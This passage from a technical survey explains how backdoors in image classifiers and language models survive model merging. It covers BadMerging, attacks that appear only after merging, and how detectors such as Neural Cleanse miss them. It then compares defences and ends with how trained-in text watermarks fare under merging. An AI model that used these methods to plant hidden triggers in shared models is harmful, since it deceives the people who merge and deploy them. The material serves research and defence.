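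An attack that works at coefficients of 0 and 1 can still fail in between. Zhang and colleagues found triggered pictures that got the attacker's label at both ends but not at values such as 0.3, and they adapted the attack to deal with them. They attribute the failures to a curved boundary around the target category. But when a model picks the caption with the highest similarity, all points on a straight line between two points with the same label share that label. The features must therefore have strayed from the straight line, which the error formula allows.

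### Attacking a task that another parent supplies

The backdoored parent can also target a task that somebody else contributes. For example, the attacker could supply the CIFAR-100 model and make the merged model read a speed-limit sign with the patch on it as a stop sign. This is possible because all the parents process captions the same way, so the features of "stop sign" are identical in every parent, including those never trained on traffic signs.

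Zhang and colleagues tested one target category from each of the other five tasks, with a patch covering 1.5% of the picture. The ASR was 92.9% to 99.1% for stop signs, depending on the merging method, and lowest for one model of car, at 89.2% to 96.3%. For that car, the trigger alone reached 29.4% to 57.5%, while two existing backdoors stayed below 2.5%.

Ordinary testing of the merged model would not reveal either form of the attack. In the main experiments, mean accuracy on clean images across the six tasks differed by less than 0.2 points between merges with and without a backdoored parent.

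Adding more parents weakened the backdoor slightly. When the backdoor targeted its own parent's task, the ASR fell from 100% in a merge of two models to 92.5% in a merge of eight. The coefficient was 0.3 throughout, so the other parents' updates must have caused the decline. In equal averages of models trained on the same task, the ASR stayed above 90% even as adding models reduced each parent's share.

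A larger CLIP model was harder to attack through another parent's task. For the same car category, the ASR was 79.0% to 88.4%, depending on the merging method. These rates are far above those of ordinary backdoors but below the more than 90% success that *BadMerging* claims. When the attack targeted the parent's own task, the larger model's ASR was at least 94.5%.

Zhang and colleagues left text generation for future work. Yuan and colleagues' backdoor kept an attack success rate of 100% in a merge of three language models, so backdoors can survive merging in language models as well as in image classifiers.

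### Defences

Zhang and colleagues tried four existing defences, two of which inspect a model for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each category and flags a model if one category has an anomaly score above 2. The backdoored merged models scored between 0.89 and 1.78, and the clean ones scored 0.89 and 1.48. MM-BD, which applies a statistical test to the model's largest margins, also flagged none of the backdoored models. Neither method worked better on the attacker's parent before merging.

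Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little to ordinary accuracy, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. By the time it had reduced the merged model's accuracy on the target task to below 50%, the attack success rate had fallen by only about 11% for CIFAR-100 and 0.7% for the other task.

The fourth defence, Scale-up, checks each incoming picture for a trigger. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of clean pictures, it missed 43.5% of the triggered ones on average, so an attacker who can submit several pictures would soon get one through.

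A defence designed for merged models has since done much better. Zhu and colleagues train an extra model to give the right answer despite disturbances meant to mislead it, then blend it with the backdoored merged model. The method requires a set of ordinary images (they used 10,000 ImageNet photos) but no knowledge of the trigger. They tested it on a merge of six models in which a CIFAR-100 parent carried the *BadMerging* attack on the car task.

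| Model | ASR on the car task | Mean accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model before the defence | 98.4 | 63.6 |
| After subtracting an estimated backdoor update | 64.2 | 42.9 |
| After general training against adversarial examples | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| After the defence by Zhu and colleagues | 0.5 | 58.7 |

Most of the drop in mean accuracy came from two of the six tasks. The new defence lowered accuracy on satellite images from 62.2% to 45.7% and on traffic signs from 43.1% to 33.3%, while the other four tasks lost less than 3 points each. A user who needs the merged model for satellite images might not accept that loss.

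The same experiments suggest why a specially trained parent is necessary. The trigger alone made a car model, fine-tuned separately and unconnected with the attacker, choose the attacker's label on 79.3% of triggered pictures. Adding an ordinary clean parent does little if that parent also responds to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues then tested their defence against an attack they had adapted to it, and the ASR still fell from almost 100% to 2.4%. Other researchers may well find a stronger attack.

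### Behaviour that appears only after merging

In the *BadMerging* experiments, the CIFAR-100 parent without a working backdoor gave the attacker's label on less than 1% of triggered pictures when tested alone. Merged models that contained this parent did so on 11% to 52%. Fine-tuning had evidently made this parent resistant to the trigger, and the merge kept only part of that fine-tuning. Merging can therefore weaken resistance to a backdoor as well as the backdoor itself.

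Zhu and colleagues measured a related effect on tasks the attacker was not targeting. The trigger changed 55.6% of the separate models' predictions and 69.6% of the merged model's. With another combination of tasks, the share rose from 32.3% to 88.1% after merging.

An attacker can also design a backdoor that is inactive in the contributed model and active after merging, so testing the parents separately is not enough to rule one out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor.

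## Locating a backdoor in the weights and removing it during a merge

Testing each parent separately can miss a backdoor, so some researchers look for it in the weights instead. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Stanisław Pawlak, Jan Dubiński and colleagues treat a backdoor as something one can add to a model or subtract from it. They fine-tune the same base twice for the same task, once with the backdoor and once without, and take the difference:

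b = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

They call b the backdoor vector. A task vector is measured from the base model, so the task vector of a backdoored model contains both the task and the backdoor. In the toy film-review classifier, subtracting the clean weights (1.4, −1, 0) from the backdoored weights (1.4, −1, 5) gives the backdoor vector (0, 0, 5), which contains only the teapot bonus.

In a real network, the difference may also contain much that has nothing to do with the trigger. Even without a backdoor, two training runs on the same data end at different weights. Pawlak and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.56 between task vectors from the same task, CIFAR-100. If two such vectors have the same length, the difference between them is more than 90% as long as either one. Unless the clean and backdoored runs use the same random choices, much of b may be ordinary variation between runs.

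### Adding the backdoor back in steps

Pawlak and colleagues added multiples of b to the clean model. The resulting weights, θ_clean + λb, are those of the clean model at λ = 0 and the backdoored model at λ = 1. As λ rose, the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The clean model already has the full skill, so only the backdoor depends on how much of b is added.

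A merge dilutes the backdoor more than the skill for the same reason as in the toy classifier. When one backdoored parent and nine clean ones have learned the same task and each has a share of 0.1, the merged model keeps the skill at close to full strength but only a tenth of b.

Pawlak and colleagues ran this test with CLIP image classifiers, using CIFAR-100 and a set of 100 ImageNet categories. They compared a fixed trigger pattern with one that the attacker fits to the base model's weaknesses, as in *BadMerging*. The table gives the merged model's ASR in per cent, averaged over five target categories.

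| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pattern fitted to the base model | 27.3 | 84.0 |

The fixed trigger had almost no effect at a share of one tenth. The fitted trigger still worked on most of the ImageNet pictures, but its result on CIFAR-100 was far below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues reported for equal averages of models with the same task. Success evidently depends a good deal on the dataset and perhaps on the target category, since the CIFAR-100 figure has a standard deviation of 12 points. Clean accuracy was within 0.1 points of that of a merge of ten clean parents in all four cases.

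Whether a backdoor survives merging also depends on what the other parents were trained on. In merges of six models with a coefficient of 0.2, the fitted trigger's attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was 34.9% when the five clean parents had learned the same task, and 99.9% when they had learned other tasks. Pawlak and colleagues also show that an attacker can make both kinds of backdoor considerably more resistant to merging.

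### Subtracting a known backdoor

If adding a backdoor vector strengthens an attack, subtracting it should weaken the attack. A defender doesn't have the attacker's vector, so Pawlak and colleagues suggest using a substitute. The defender trains a simple backdoor on any dataset, for example with a white square as its trigger, and computes its vector v. The defender then subtracts a multiple of v from the merged model:

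θ_repaired = θ_merged − cv

This can be done without knowing the attacker's trigger, target label or data, or which parent carries the backdoor. The next table shows, in per cent, the effect on the fitted trigger in the merges of ten models.

| c | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet categories | Accuracy, ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 27.3 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
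| 0.1 | 25.6 | 89.8 | 78.8 | 85.9 |
| 0.3 | 20.7 | 89.6 | 66.8 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 89.1 | 50.7 | 85.2 |

At c = 0.5, the defence lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points and the attack success rate (ASR) by more than half on CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet categories, half of the triggered pictures still got the attacker's label. Strengthened backdoors were harder to remove. On CIFAR-100 with the white square, the ASR of the strongest one fell only from 97.2% to 94.7% at c = 0.3, and to 64.9% at c = 0.5. On the ImageNet categories, it was still 99% at c = 0.5.

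Pawlak and colleagues expect the defence to carry over to unknown attacks because backdoor vectors resemble one another. The cosine similarity between vectors for fixed and fitted triggers was 0.50 to 0.67, depending on the dataset. If the subtracted vector v and the backdoor vector b have the same length and a similarity of 0.5, subtracting all of v removes half of b, but it also moves the weights by 0.87 times that length in a direction perpendicular to b. That perpendicular movement doesn't weaken the backdoor and may damage ordinary skills.

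Some of the similarity could be an artefact of the calculation. Suppose three training runs have no backdoor and differ only by independent random variation of equal size. Subtracting the third run's weights from those of each of the other two gives two differences with an expected similarity of about 0.5, because both include the third run's variation. Backdoor vectors measured from a shared clean model would have the same problem.

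Tests of the vectors' effects are better evidence. Adding one backdoor's vector to a model strengthened another attack whose trigger came from a different random seed or sat in another corner of the picture. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different target categories or tasks, neither of which the defender knows. A fixed trigger's vector strengthened the attack with a fitted trigger, but a fitted trigger's vector did not strengthen the attack with a fixed one. The defence relies on the first effect, because the defender subtracts a fixed trigger's vector to stop a fitted one.

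Zhu and colleagues tested subtraction on a merge of six tasks. It left the car attack mostly working and lowered mean accuracy by more than 20 points. After trying several values, they had set c to 2.0, four times the largest value in the table above, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. On a larger CLIP model, the ASR rose from 85.0% to 90.3% after subtraction. Against a backdoor trained with LoRA, subtraction lowered the ASR from 86.1% to 8.6%, but mean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 38.8%. Zhu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but Pawlak and colleagues also describe subtraction as a simple baseline and not a robust solution.

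### Resetting suspicious weights to the base

Subtraction changes every weight along one direction. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, instead choose individual weights and return them to their base values. They multiply every task vector by a mask M, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each weight:

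θ_merged = θ_base + λ_1(M ⊙ τ_1) + … + λ_k(M ⊙ τ_k)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication weight by weight. The merged model keeps the base weight where M is 0 and includes the updates where M is 1. The method also enlarges the remaining updates to make up for those it removes.

Yang and colleagues designed their method around two masks, one for weights where the tasks interfere with each other and one for weights that seem to carry a backdoor, but in practice they train a single mask for both purposes. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method searches for a perturbation of each task's images that could stand in for the trigger. It alternates between this search and adjusting the mask so that the merged model gives confident answers on both the original and the perturbed images.

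The defender needs unlabelled test pictures from every task, but no information about the trigger or the backdoored parents. The base model must be clean, because resetting a weight would otherwise restore any backdoor in the base.

One weakness of training for confidence is that a model can satisfy it by confidently giving the attacker's label. Nothing in this part of the training directly rewards the correct label, which may partly explain the modest results. In the main test, Yang and colleagues merged six CLIP classifiers. The ones for aerial scenes and satellite images had backdoors. The figures are percentages.

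| Model | ASR, aerial scenes | ASR, satellite images | Mean accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored parents, tested separately | 98.4 | 100 | – |
| Plain average | 86.2 | 100 | 71.5 |
| Best earlier merging method | 46.0 | 95.7 | 85.9 |
| Merge with the safety mask | 43.4 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Clean parents, tested separately | 42.1 | 24.4 | 91.2 |

With the mask, the attack success rate (ASR) for aerial scenes was almost as low as a clean model's, but an earlier method with no defence against backdoors had already come close. The satellite backdoor still worked on most pictures. The mask made more difference with four backdoored parents, where the mean ASR on the four affected tasks was 34.0%, against 44.5% for the earlier method, though accuracy was 0.7 points lower. The ASR on three of those tasks was at or below that of separate clean models, but on satellite images it was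 still 82.6%.

A separate clean model may be the wrong comparison for a merge. Yang and colleagues found that merging raised the ASR even on tasks whose own parents were clean, and they call this backdoor transfer. In their explanation, backdoored parents pass on harmful changes in weights that all the tasks use. But plain averaging gave nearly the same ASR on satellite images whichever of the other parents had backdoors:

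- 83.6% when only the texture parent had one
- 83.5% when the texture and house-number parents did
- 85.6% when the handwritten-digit and car parents did

The small differences suggest that averaging had removed much of the satellite parent's resistance to the trigger, as happened in the *BadMerging* experiments. A merge of six clean parents would test this. When the satellite parent was clean, merges with the safety mask had an ASR of 39.5% or 57.5% on satellite images, depending on which other parents had backdoors. Compared with those figures, the satellite parent's own backdoor added 28 to 46 points in the main test.

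Adding clean parents helped more than the mask did. With two backdoored parents, the mean ASR over all six tasks was 37.7% for the best earlier method and 35.8% with the mask. When Yang and colleagues added one clean parent for each of the two affected tasks, it fell to 24.5%, about the same as for separate clean models. Plain averaging with the same extra parents gave 29.5%.

Yang and colleagues also added the *BadMerging* attack to these merges. The mean ASR over six tasks rose by 0.6 points with two backdoored parents and by 1.1 points with four, and they conclude that their defence stops the attack. But the ASR may have risen more on one of the tasks, and the attack was not designed to evade the mask.

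### Training a new parent in feature space

The June 2026 defence by Zhu and colleagues works on the features that CLIP computes for each picture, without identifying which weights carry the backdoor. It ends with an ordinary merge of two models.

CLIP's score for each label is a weighted sum of the features, so a change in the features that is perpendicular to every label's weight vector does not affect any score. In a repaired model, a trigger should change the features only in this harmless way. Zhu and colleagues use this idea to build a substitute for the unknown trigger in two steps.

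The method first divides the 512-dimensional feature space into a 16-dimensional part and the remainder, so that the merged model can label ordinary pictures well from the remainder but poorly from the 16 dimensions. It then searches for a pattern to add to every picture, which need not look like the attacker's trigger. In the merged model, the pattern should move the 16-dimensional part as far as possible. It should also move that part to about the same place for every picture, because triggered pictures tend to have features that cluster tightly. In the unmodified base model, the pattern should leave the remainder almost unchanged.

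Next, they train a new model, starting from the base, to label pictures correctly with and without this pattern. During training they repeatedly adjust the pattern to make the task harder. They also blend the new model's features with those of the backdoored merged model and train on the blend. Because averaging weights roughly averages features, this prepares the new model for the final merge without anyone having to build a merged model at every step:

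θ_repaired = (1 − α)θ_merged + αθ_new

Merging with α = 0.5 halves the backdoor vector, as it would with any clean model. But unlike an ordinary clean model, the new model has learned to resist disturbances similar to the trigger.

In the main test, this defence almost eliminated the attack on the car task but lowered mean accuracy by about 5 points. The table gives results for other set-ups, as percentages before and after the defence. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photos in ten categories.

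| Set-up | ASR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, attack on cars | 94.9 → 2.4 | 71.9 → 73.3 |
| Different tasks, attack on CIFAR-10 | 100 → 10.4 | 82.1 → 80.7 |
| Larger CLIP model, attack on cars | 85.0 → 0.9 | 65.0 → 61.9 |
| Two attackers, on cars and CIFAR-10 | 89.5 → 0.7 and 94.3 → 9.8 | 69.0 → 67.7 |
| Backdoor trained with LoRA, attack on cars | 86.1 → 3.8 | 58.4 → 54.5 |

The 10% results for CIFAR-10 mean that the backdoor has disappeared, because the attacker's label was "automobile" and a tenth of the test pictures show automobiles. A separate CIFAR-10 model gave that label to 10.6% of triggered pictures.

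Much of the success seems to come from the substitute pattern. Zhu and colleagues trained on pictures with the pattern using two existing methods, SAM and PAM, which look for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. In the main test these lowered the ASR to 10.0% and 4.4%, but mean accuracy was only 40.6% and 46.7%, about 18 and 12 points below the full defence. So the additional training on blended features mostly helped preserve accuracy. Against the backdoor trained with LoRA, both existing methods did about as well as the full defence.

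### Comparing the three defences

The figures for subtraction come from the test by Zhu and colleagues, so they can be compared directly with those for feature-space training. For masking, the starting point is the best earlier merging method, and the ASR is the mean over the two tasks whose parent models were backdoored.

| | Subtraction | Masking | Feature-space training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | Labelled pictures from any task, to train a known backdoor | Unlabelled pictures from every merged task and a clean base | Labelled ordinary pictures (10,000 in the tests) and a clean base |
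| ASR | 98.4 → 64.2 | 70.8 → 64.5 | 98.4 → 0.5 |
| Mean accuracy | 63.6 → 42.9 | 85.9 → 85.2 | 63.6 → 58.7 |
| ASR when the attacker adapted to the defence | not tested | not tested | 2.4 |

Feature-space training has by far the lowest residual ASR of the three methods, and it is the only one whose developers tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker trained the backdoored parent to give triggered images features similar to those of real images from the target class. Subtraction had a residual ASR of 80.1% under the same attack, even though the attacker had not adapted the attack to subtraction.

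Masking is harder to compare with other methods because Zhu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, and Yang and colleagues used other tasks and mostly another type of backdoor. Masking preserved accuracy well, but so did the earlier merging method it builds on. For a user who can find a trustworthy model for each suspicious task, adding those models to the merge may be the better first step, and it works together with the mask.

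The three sets of experiments cover only image classifiers built on CLIP. The feature-space method relies on CLIP's fixed label lists and a set of labelled pictures, and neither has an obvious equivalent in a model that writes free text. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against the strengthened backdoors that Pawlak and colleagues describe.

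## Text watermarks trained into open-weight models

Users hope that merging will remove a backdoor, but a developer who trains a text watermark into a model wants it to survive merging. Anyone who downloads the model can merge it, and the developer still wants to recognise the merged model's text. Most research on the subject uses the red-green watermark, originally designed for models that run on a company's own servers.

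### How the red-green watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the method. The software that generates the text repeats four steps for every token:

1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key to set a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
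3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token as usual.

The lists change with every preceding token, but anyone with the key can recreate them from the finished text without running the model.

The effect of δ depends on how open the choice is. If the green tokens together have a probability of q before the change, their probability afterwards is

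q e^δ / (1 − q + q e^δ)

With δ = 2, a green probability of 25% rises to 71%, while one of 2% rises only to 13%. If a model gives "Obama" a 98% probability after "Barack", it will still write "Obama" 87% of the time when "Obama" is red and all the alternatives are green. This limits the damage to the text, but predictable passages, such as computer code, carry little of the watermark as a result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token texts with a strict test, and the texts they missed were mostly predictable, often passages the model had memorised.

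### The detection score

To test a text, the detector counts its green tokens and computes

z = (g − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ))

where g is the share of green tokens, γ is the share expected by chance and T is the number of tokens. For unmarked text, z is 0 on average and has a standard deviation of about 1. A cut-off of 2.33 therefore wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a cut-off of 4, which would flag about 3 in 100,000.

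The next table shows how quickly detection fails as the bias weakens, for 200-token texts with γ = 0.25. The last column gives the percentage of texts above the 1% cut-off, assuming each token is independently green with probability g.

| Share of green tokens (g) | Green tokens out of 200 | z | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 90 | 6.53 | over 99.9% |
| 0.40 | 80 | 4.90 | 99% |
| 0.35 | 70 | 3.27 | 79% |
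| 0.32 | 64 | 2.29 | 47% |
| 0.28 | 56 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 0.25 (no watermark) | 50 | 0 | 1% |

A text with 64 green tokens falls just short of the cut-off. A model that averages 64 still produces clearly more green tokens than chance would, but the detector misses more than half of its texts. A low detection rate therefore doesn't mean the watermark is gone. Because z grows with the square root of T, the same model's texts would have an average z of 4.57 if they were four times as long, and the detector would catch almost all of them.

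The z test's cut-off is only approximate, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the test flags unmarked texts more often than its nominal false-positive rate. An exact test based on the number of green tokens avoids this, but only if the software decides separately for each token whether it is green, instead of making every green list the same size.

### Moving the watermark into the weights

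Users who run a model themselves can leave out the software that adds δ. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn to produce the bias on its own. They used a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The teacher was Llama 2 7B with the watermarking software, and the student began as the same model without it.

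During training, the teacher reads ordinary web text and predicts the next token at each position. The software adds the green bias to these predictions, and training adjusts the student to match the result. In symbols, the student's weights θ minimise

L(θ) = Σ KL( w(p_base) ‖ p_θ )

Here p_base and p_θ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, w adds the watermark, and the sum runs over all positions in the text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Training took 5,000 steps, or about six hours on four processors.

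The number of preceding tokens that determine the green list affected how well the student learned the watermark. The table gives the median p-value for 200-token texts with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would contain at least as many green tokens.

| Preceding tokens used | Software adds the bias | Student model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
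| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

If the green list doesn't depend on any preceding tokens, the whole text uses the same list, which is easy to learn but also easy for outsiders to work out. If it depends on one preceding token, the student has to learn a different list for every token in the vocabulary. The student did this fairly well, with a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to about 87 green tokens out of 200. With two preceding tokens, it has to learn a list for every pair, and its watermark was barely detectable. Training for five times as long lowered the p-value in this case from 0.1 to 0.012.

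The watermark also made the text less natural. Researchers usually measure this by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. The perplexity was 11.8 for the original model, 16.5 when the software added the bias with one preceding token, and 17.6 for the student.

Gu and colleagues also trained students on texts that the teacher had written with the watermark. This requires only the texts, so an outsider could use a company's watermarked output to copy its watermark into another model. A model they trained this way gave harmful answers to 71% of the harmful questions they asked, and the median p-value for the watermark in those answers was 0.002. They conclude that a watermark can show that a language model wrote a text but shouldn't be used to blame a particular model.

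Two other distilled watermarks, AAR and KTH, reappear in the merging experiments. AAR, a scheme by Scott Aaronson, uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every possible next token a random number between 0 and 1. The software then picks a token with both a high number and a high probability. KTH, named after its developers, instead takes the random numbers from a long secret sequence, with a new set for each position in the text. Its detector searches for the best alignment between the text and that sequence.

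None of the trained-in watermarks lasted when Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the students further on ordinary text. They did not test merging.

### Merging compared with other modifications

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) compares merging with other changes users commonly make to downloaded models, such as quantization and pruning. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both make the model smaller or cheaper to run.

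Besides distilled watermarks, the tests covered two that developers write directly into the weights. *GaussMark* (2025) describes one that adds random noise, generated from a secret key, to chosen weights. The detector tests whether a text is statistically related to that noise. The other, called Unremovable, adds a fixed random preference for some tokens at the model's output.

Gloaguen and colleagues embedded each watermark in Llama-2-7B and tested whether they could detect it in 100 texts of 200 tokens each. The figures are the percentages of texts in which they detected it. They set the detectors to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts, so a model with no watermark left would score about 5. The merges are SLERP blends of the watermarked model and the original.

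| Modification | Red-green | KTH | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 81 | 99 | 98 |
| 4-bit quantization | 98–99 | 77–78 | 95–97 | 98–99 |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100 | 76–89 | 91–97 | – |
| Merge, marked share 0.9 | 98 | 52 | 97 | 98 |
| Merge, marked share 0.7 | 82 | 18 | 82 | 98 |
| Merge, marked share 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 68 | 93 |
| Merge, marked share 0.3 | 17 | 11 | 33 | 83 |
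| Merge, marked share 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 10 | 29 | 23 |

Quantization and pruning hardly affected the watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that both techniques are designed to keep the smaller model close to the one they start from, which preserves the watermark along with the model's other behaviour. Merging with the original model moves the weights towards those of a model that has no watermark. Fine-tuning on unmarked text has a similar effect because it teaches the model to write without the watermark's bias.

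The high scores for Unremovable are misleading. Its token preferences are stored in a component that Llama models normally lack, so users can delete that component. The merging formula, SLERP, also preserves more of this watermark than plain averaging would. The original model has only zeros in that component, and SLERP treats a list of zeros as perpendicular to any other list, so an equal merge multiplies the preferences by 0.71 instead of 0.5.

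When the fine-tuning data was mathematics instead of web text, the red-green watermark was still detectable in 55% of news-style texts. But all the watermarks became much weaker in answers to mathematics questions. This matters because people who fine-tune a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to put the red-green watermark in weights that later training would be less likely to overwrite. They watermarked a model, fine-tuned it until the watermark was gone, and noted which weights had moved back towards their original values. They then started again and trained the watermark into only those weights, assuming that the others had removed it. In equal merges, detection rose from 50% to 59%, but the method didn't help consistently against other modifications.

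They point out that merging with the original model is a harsher test than most watermarks would face in practice. If a developer releases only the watermarked version, other people's fine-tuned models will all descend from it, so people will have only watermarked models to merge.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) relies on similar secrecy. Its watermark changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each token, and the developer never publishes the original version of that layer. Because the rest of the network is the same in both models, blending in the original layer would weaken the watermark's bias in exact proportion to the original's share, but users can't do this without that layer. The method is no use for models whose original weights are already public, which includes most of the models in these experiments. As recently as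 August 2026, Bakshi and colleagues described poor resistance to merging and other later changes as a key limitation of existing watermarks for open models.

### Equal merges with the unmarked model

Scharff and colleagues tested merging in more detail in July 2026, with newer models and a stricter detector that wrongly flags only 1% of unmarked texts. They watermarked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then merged it in equal parts with the unmarked original. The detection rate for English texts fell from about 88% to 7% for AAR, from 90% to 2% for KTH and from 89% to 34% for GaussMark.

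These percentages exaggerate how much of the signal disappeared, because the detection rate drops steeply when the average score is near the cut-off. Detection rates can be roughly converted to average scores by assuming that the detector's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A detection rate of 50%, for example, means that the average score equals the cut-off of 2.33.

| Watermark | Detected before merging | Detected after merging | Estimated average score | Signal remaining |
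|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaussMark | 89% | 34% | 3.6 → 1.9 | 54% |
| AAR | 88% | 7% | 3.5 → 0.9 | 24% |
| KTH | 90% | 2% | 3.6 → 0.3 | 8% |

The last two columns are estimates, not measurements. Real texts vary more than this calculation assumes, and the figure for KTH is very uncertain because its detection rate of 2% is so close to the 1% floor.

GaussMark's watermark is noise added to a few weights, and halving that noise left about half the signal, much as one would expect. In the merges by Gloaguen and colleagues, GaussMark's estimated score was also roughly proportional to the marked model's share.

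AAR kept only about a quarter of its signal. In the earlier example of a backdoor that depends on changes in two layers, halving the update also left a quarter of the effect. A distilled watermark could work similarly, with one layer detecting the preceding tokens and a later one favouring the matching next tokens, but the experiments did not test this.

Scharff and colleagues also distilled a red-green watermark into a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, and merged it with its unmarked original. The detection rate was 58.4% when the marked model had a share of 0.7, 27.4% at 0.5 and 9.0% at 0.3. The corresponding average scores are about 2.5, 1.7 and 1.0, so here too the signal shrank roughly in proportion to the share, with no sudden drop.

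### Why TIES keeps most of the watermark

TIES gave a very different result. When Scharff and colleagues used it to merge the marked Llama model with its original at a nominal share of one half, they still detected the distilled red-green watermark in 79.7% of English texts, 81.7% of German texts and 70.0% of answers to mathematics questions. They attribute this to TIES keeping the dominant value of each weight from one parent or the other instead of averaging the two, so most of the marked values remain.

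In their version, which uses one parent as the base, the trimming step keeps the larger half of the differences between the parents. If the differences follow a bell curve, that half accounts for 93% of the update's squared length, so trimming removes only 7%.

This doesn't explain why detection stayed high whatever share they chose, since their formula multiplies the remaining differences by that share. The merging software may rescale the coefficients so that they sum to 1. A single task vector would then always have a coefficient of 1. If the unmarked model was also the base, the merged model would receive most of the watermark's update at full size, and the 80% result would come from a merge that barely diluted the watermark.

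The result is also specific to merging two closely related models. When Scharff and colleagues replaced the original model with one of three Llama models that other groups had fine-tuned, detection after a TIES merge ranged from about 40% to 76%.

### Training the watermark to survive a merge

Scharff and colleagues propose a method called merge-adversarial training, which imitates merging while the model is still learning the watermark. It starts with two copies of the unmarked base model. One stays fixed, and training changes the other. Each step then works as follows:

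1. The fixed copy reads a piece of text and predicts the next token at every position, and the software adds the watermark to these predictions.
2. The program picks a random share α between 0.1 and 1.
3. It makes a temporary blend, αθ + (1 − α)θ_base, from the weights of the two copies.
4. It measures how far the blend's predictions are from the watermarked ones.
5. It adjusts the trainable weights θ to reduce this difference, then discards the blend.

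The loss is almost the same as in ordinary distillation:

L(θ) = Σ KL( w(p_base) ‖ p_blend )

The only change is that the blend, rather than the student, has to match the watermarked predictions. After 5,000 steps, the developer releases θ, the unblended model.

The blend's weights are θ_base + ατ. Ordinary distillation trains the update τ to produce the watermark only at α = 1, while the new method trains it to produce an equally strong watermark at every α from 0.1 to 1. An update whose effect grows in proportion to α can't do this, so training favours one whose effect is already strong at a small α and then levels off. The trigger signal in the earlier example similarly reaches full strength at a small α.

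The next table compares the two kinds of training after a merge with the unmarked original. The figures are percentages of English texts detected.

| Model and watermark | Marked share | Ordinary distillation | Merge-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AAR | 0.5 | 7 | 88 |
| Llama, KTH | 0.5 | 2 | 87 |
| Qwen, red-green | 0.7 | 58.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen, red-green | 0.5 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen, red-green | 0.3 | 9.0 | 13.8 |

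An equal merge now barely changed the detection rates for AAR and KTH, which were 84.7% and 88.5% before merging. The gains on Qwen were much smaller, and the detector still missed more than half the texts from an equal merge. Scharff and colleagues had reused their Llama settings for Qwen, so better settings might help.

Before merging, the red-green watermark on Llama was detected in 98.0% of English texts after the new training and in 98.7% after ordinary distillation, so the watermark did not survive merging simply because it was stronger to begin with. The training used only straight-line blends, but the watermark also survived SLERP merges better, by up to 51 percentage points and by 25 on average.

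In tests on a smaller Llama model with one billion parameters, the choice of shares affected both detection and text quality. When the lowest random share was 0.1, the detection rate after an equal merge was 59.7%. It fell to 54.0% when the lowest share was 0.3 and to 40.3% when it was 0.5, probably because the model had not been trained with heavier dilution. With a fixed share of 0.3, detection after an equal merge was 40.0% and the text was much less natural, with a perplexity of 9.35 instead of 6.25.

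A larger δ also helps the watermark survive, with a similar drawback. In the small model, raising δ from 2.0 to 2.5 increased detection after an equal merge from 59.7% to 89.3%, but also raised perplexity from 6.25 to 7.11. Scharff and colleagues chose 2.3 for their main experiments. They also added the bias only to the 100 most likely tokens, which avoided promoting unlikely ones and made the text more natural.

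### Merging models that descend from the watermarked release

In practice, a user might fine-tune a watermarked model on mathematics, fine-tune another copy on German, and merge the two. Both models come from the watermarked release, but fine-tuning has already damaged the watermark in each. After ordinary distillation, German fine-tuning reduced detection in English texts from 98.7% to 35.4%. After merge-adversarial training, detection fell from 98.0% to 33.8%, so that training gave no protection against fine-tuning in this case.

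It did help when the fine-tuned models were merged. For each kind of text, the table shows the percentage detected as watermarked for an equal linear merge of the mathematics and German models, next to the percentage for whichever of the two had the stronger watermark.

| Texts | Ordinary distillation: better parent | Ordinary distillation: merged | Merge-adversarial: better parent | Merge-adversarial: merged |
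|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4 | 32.6 | 36.1 | 46.6 |
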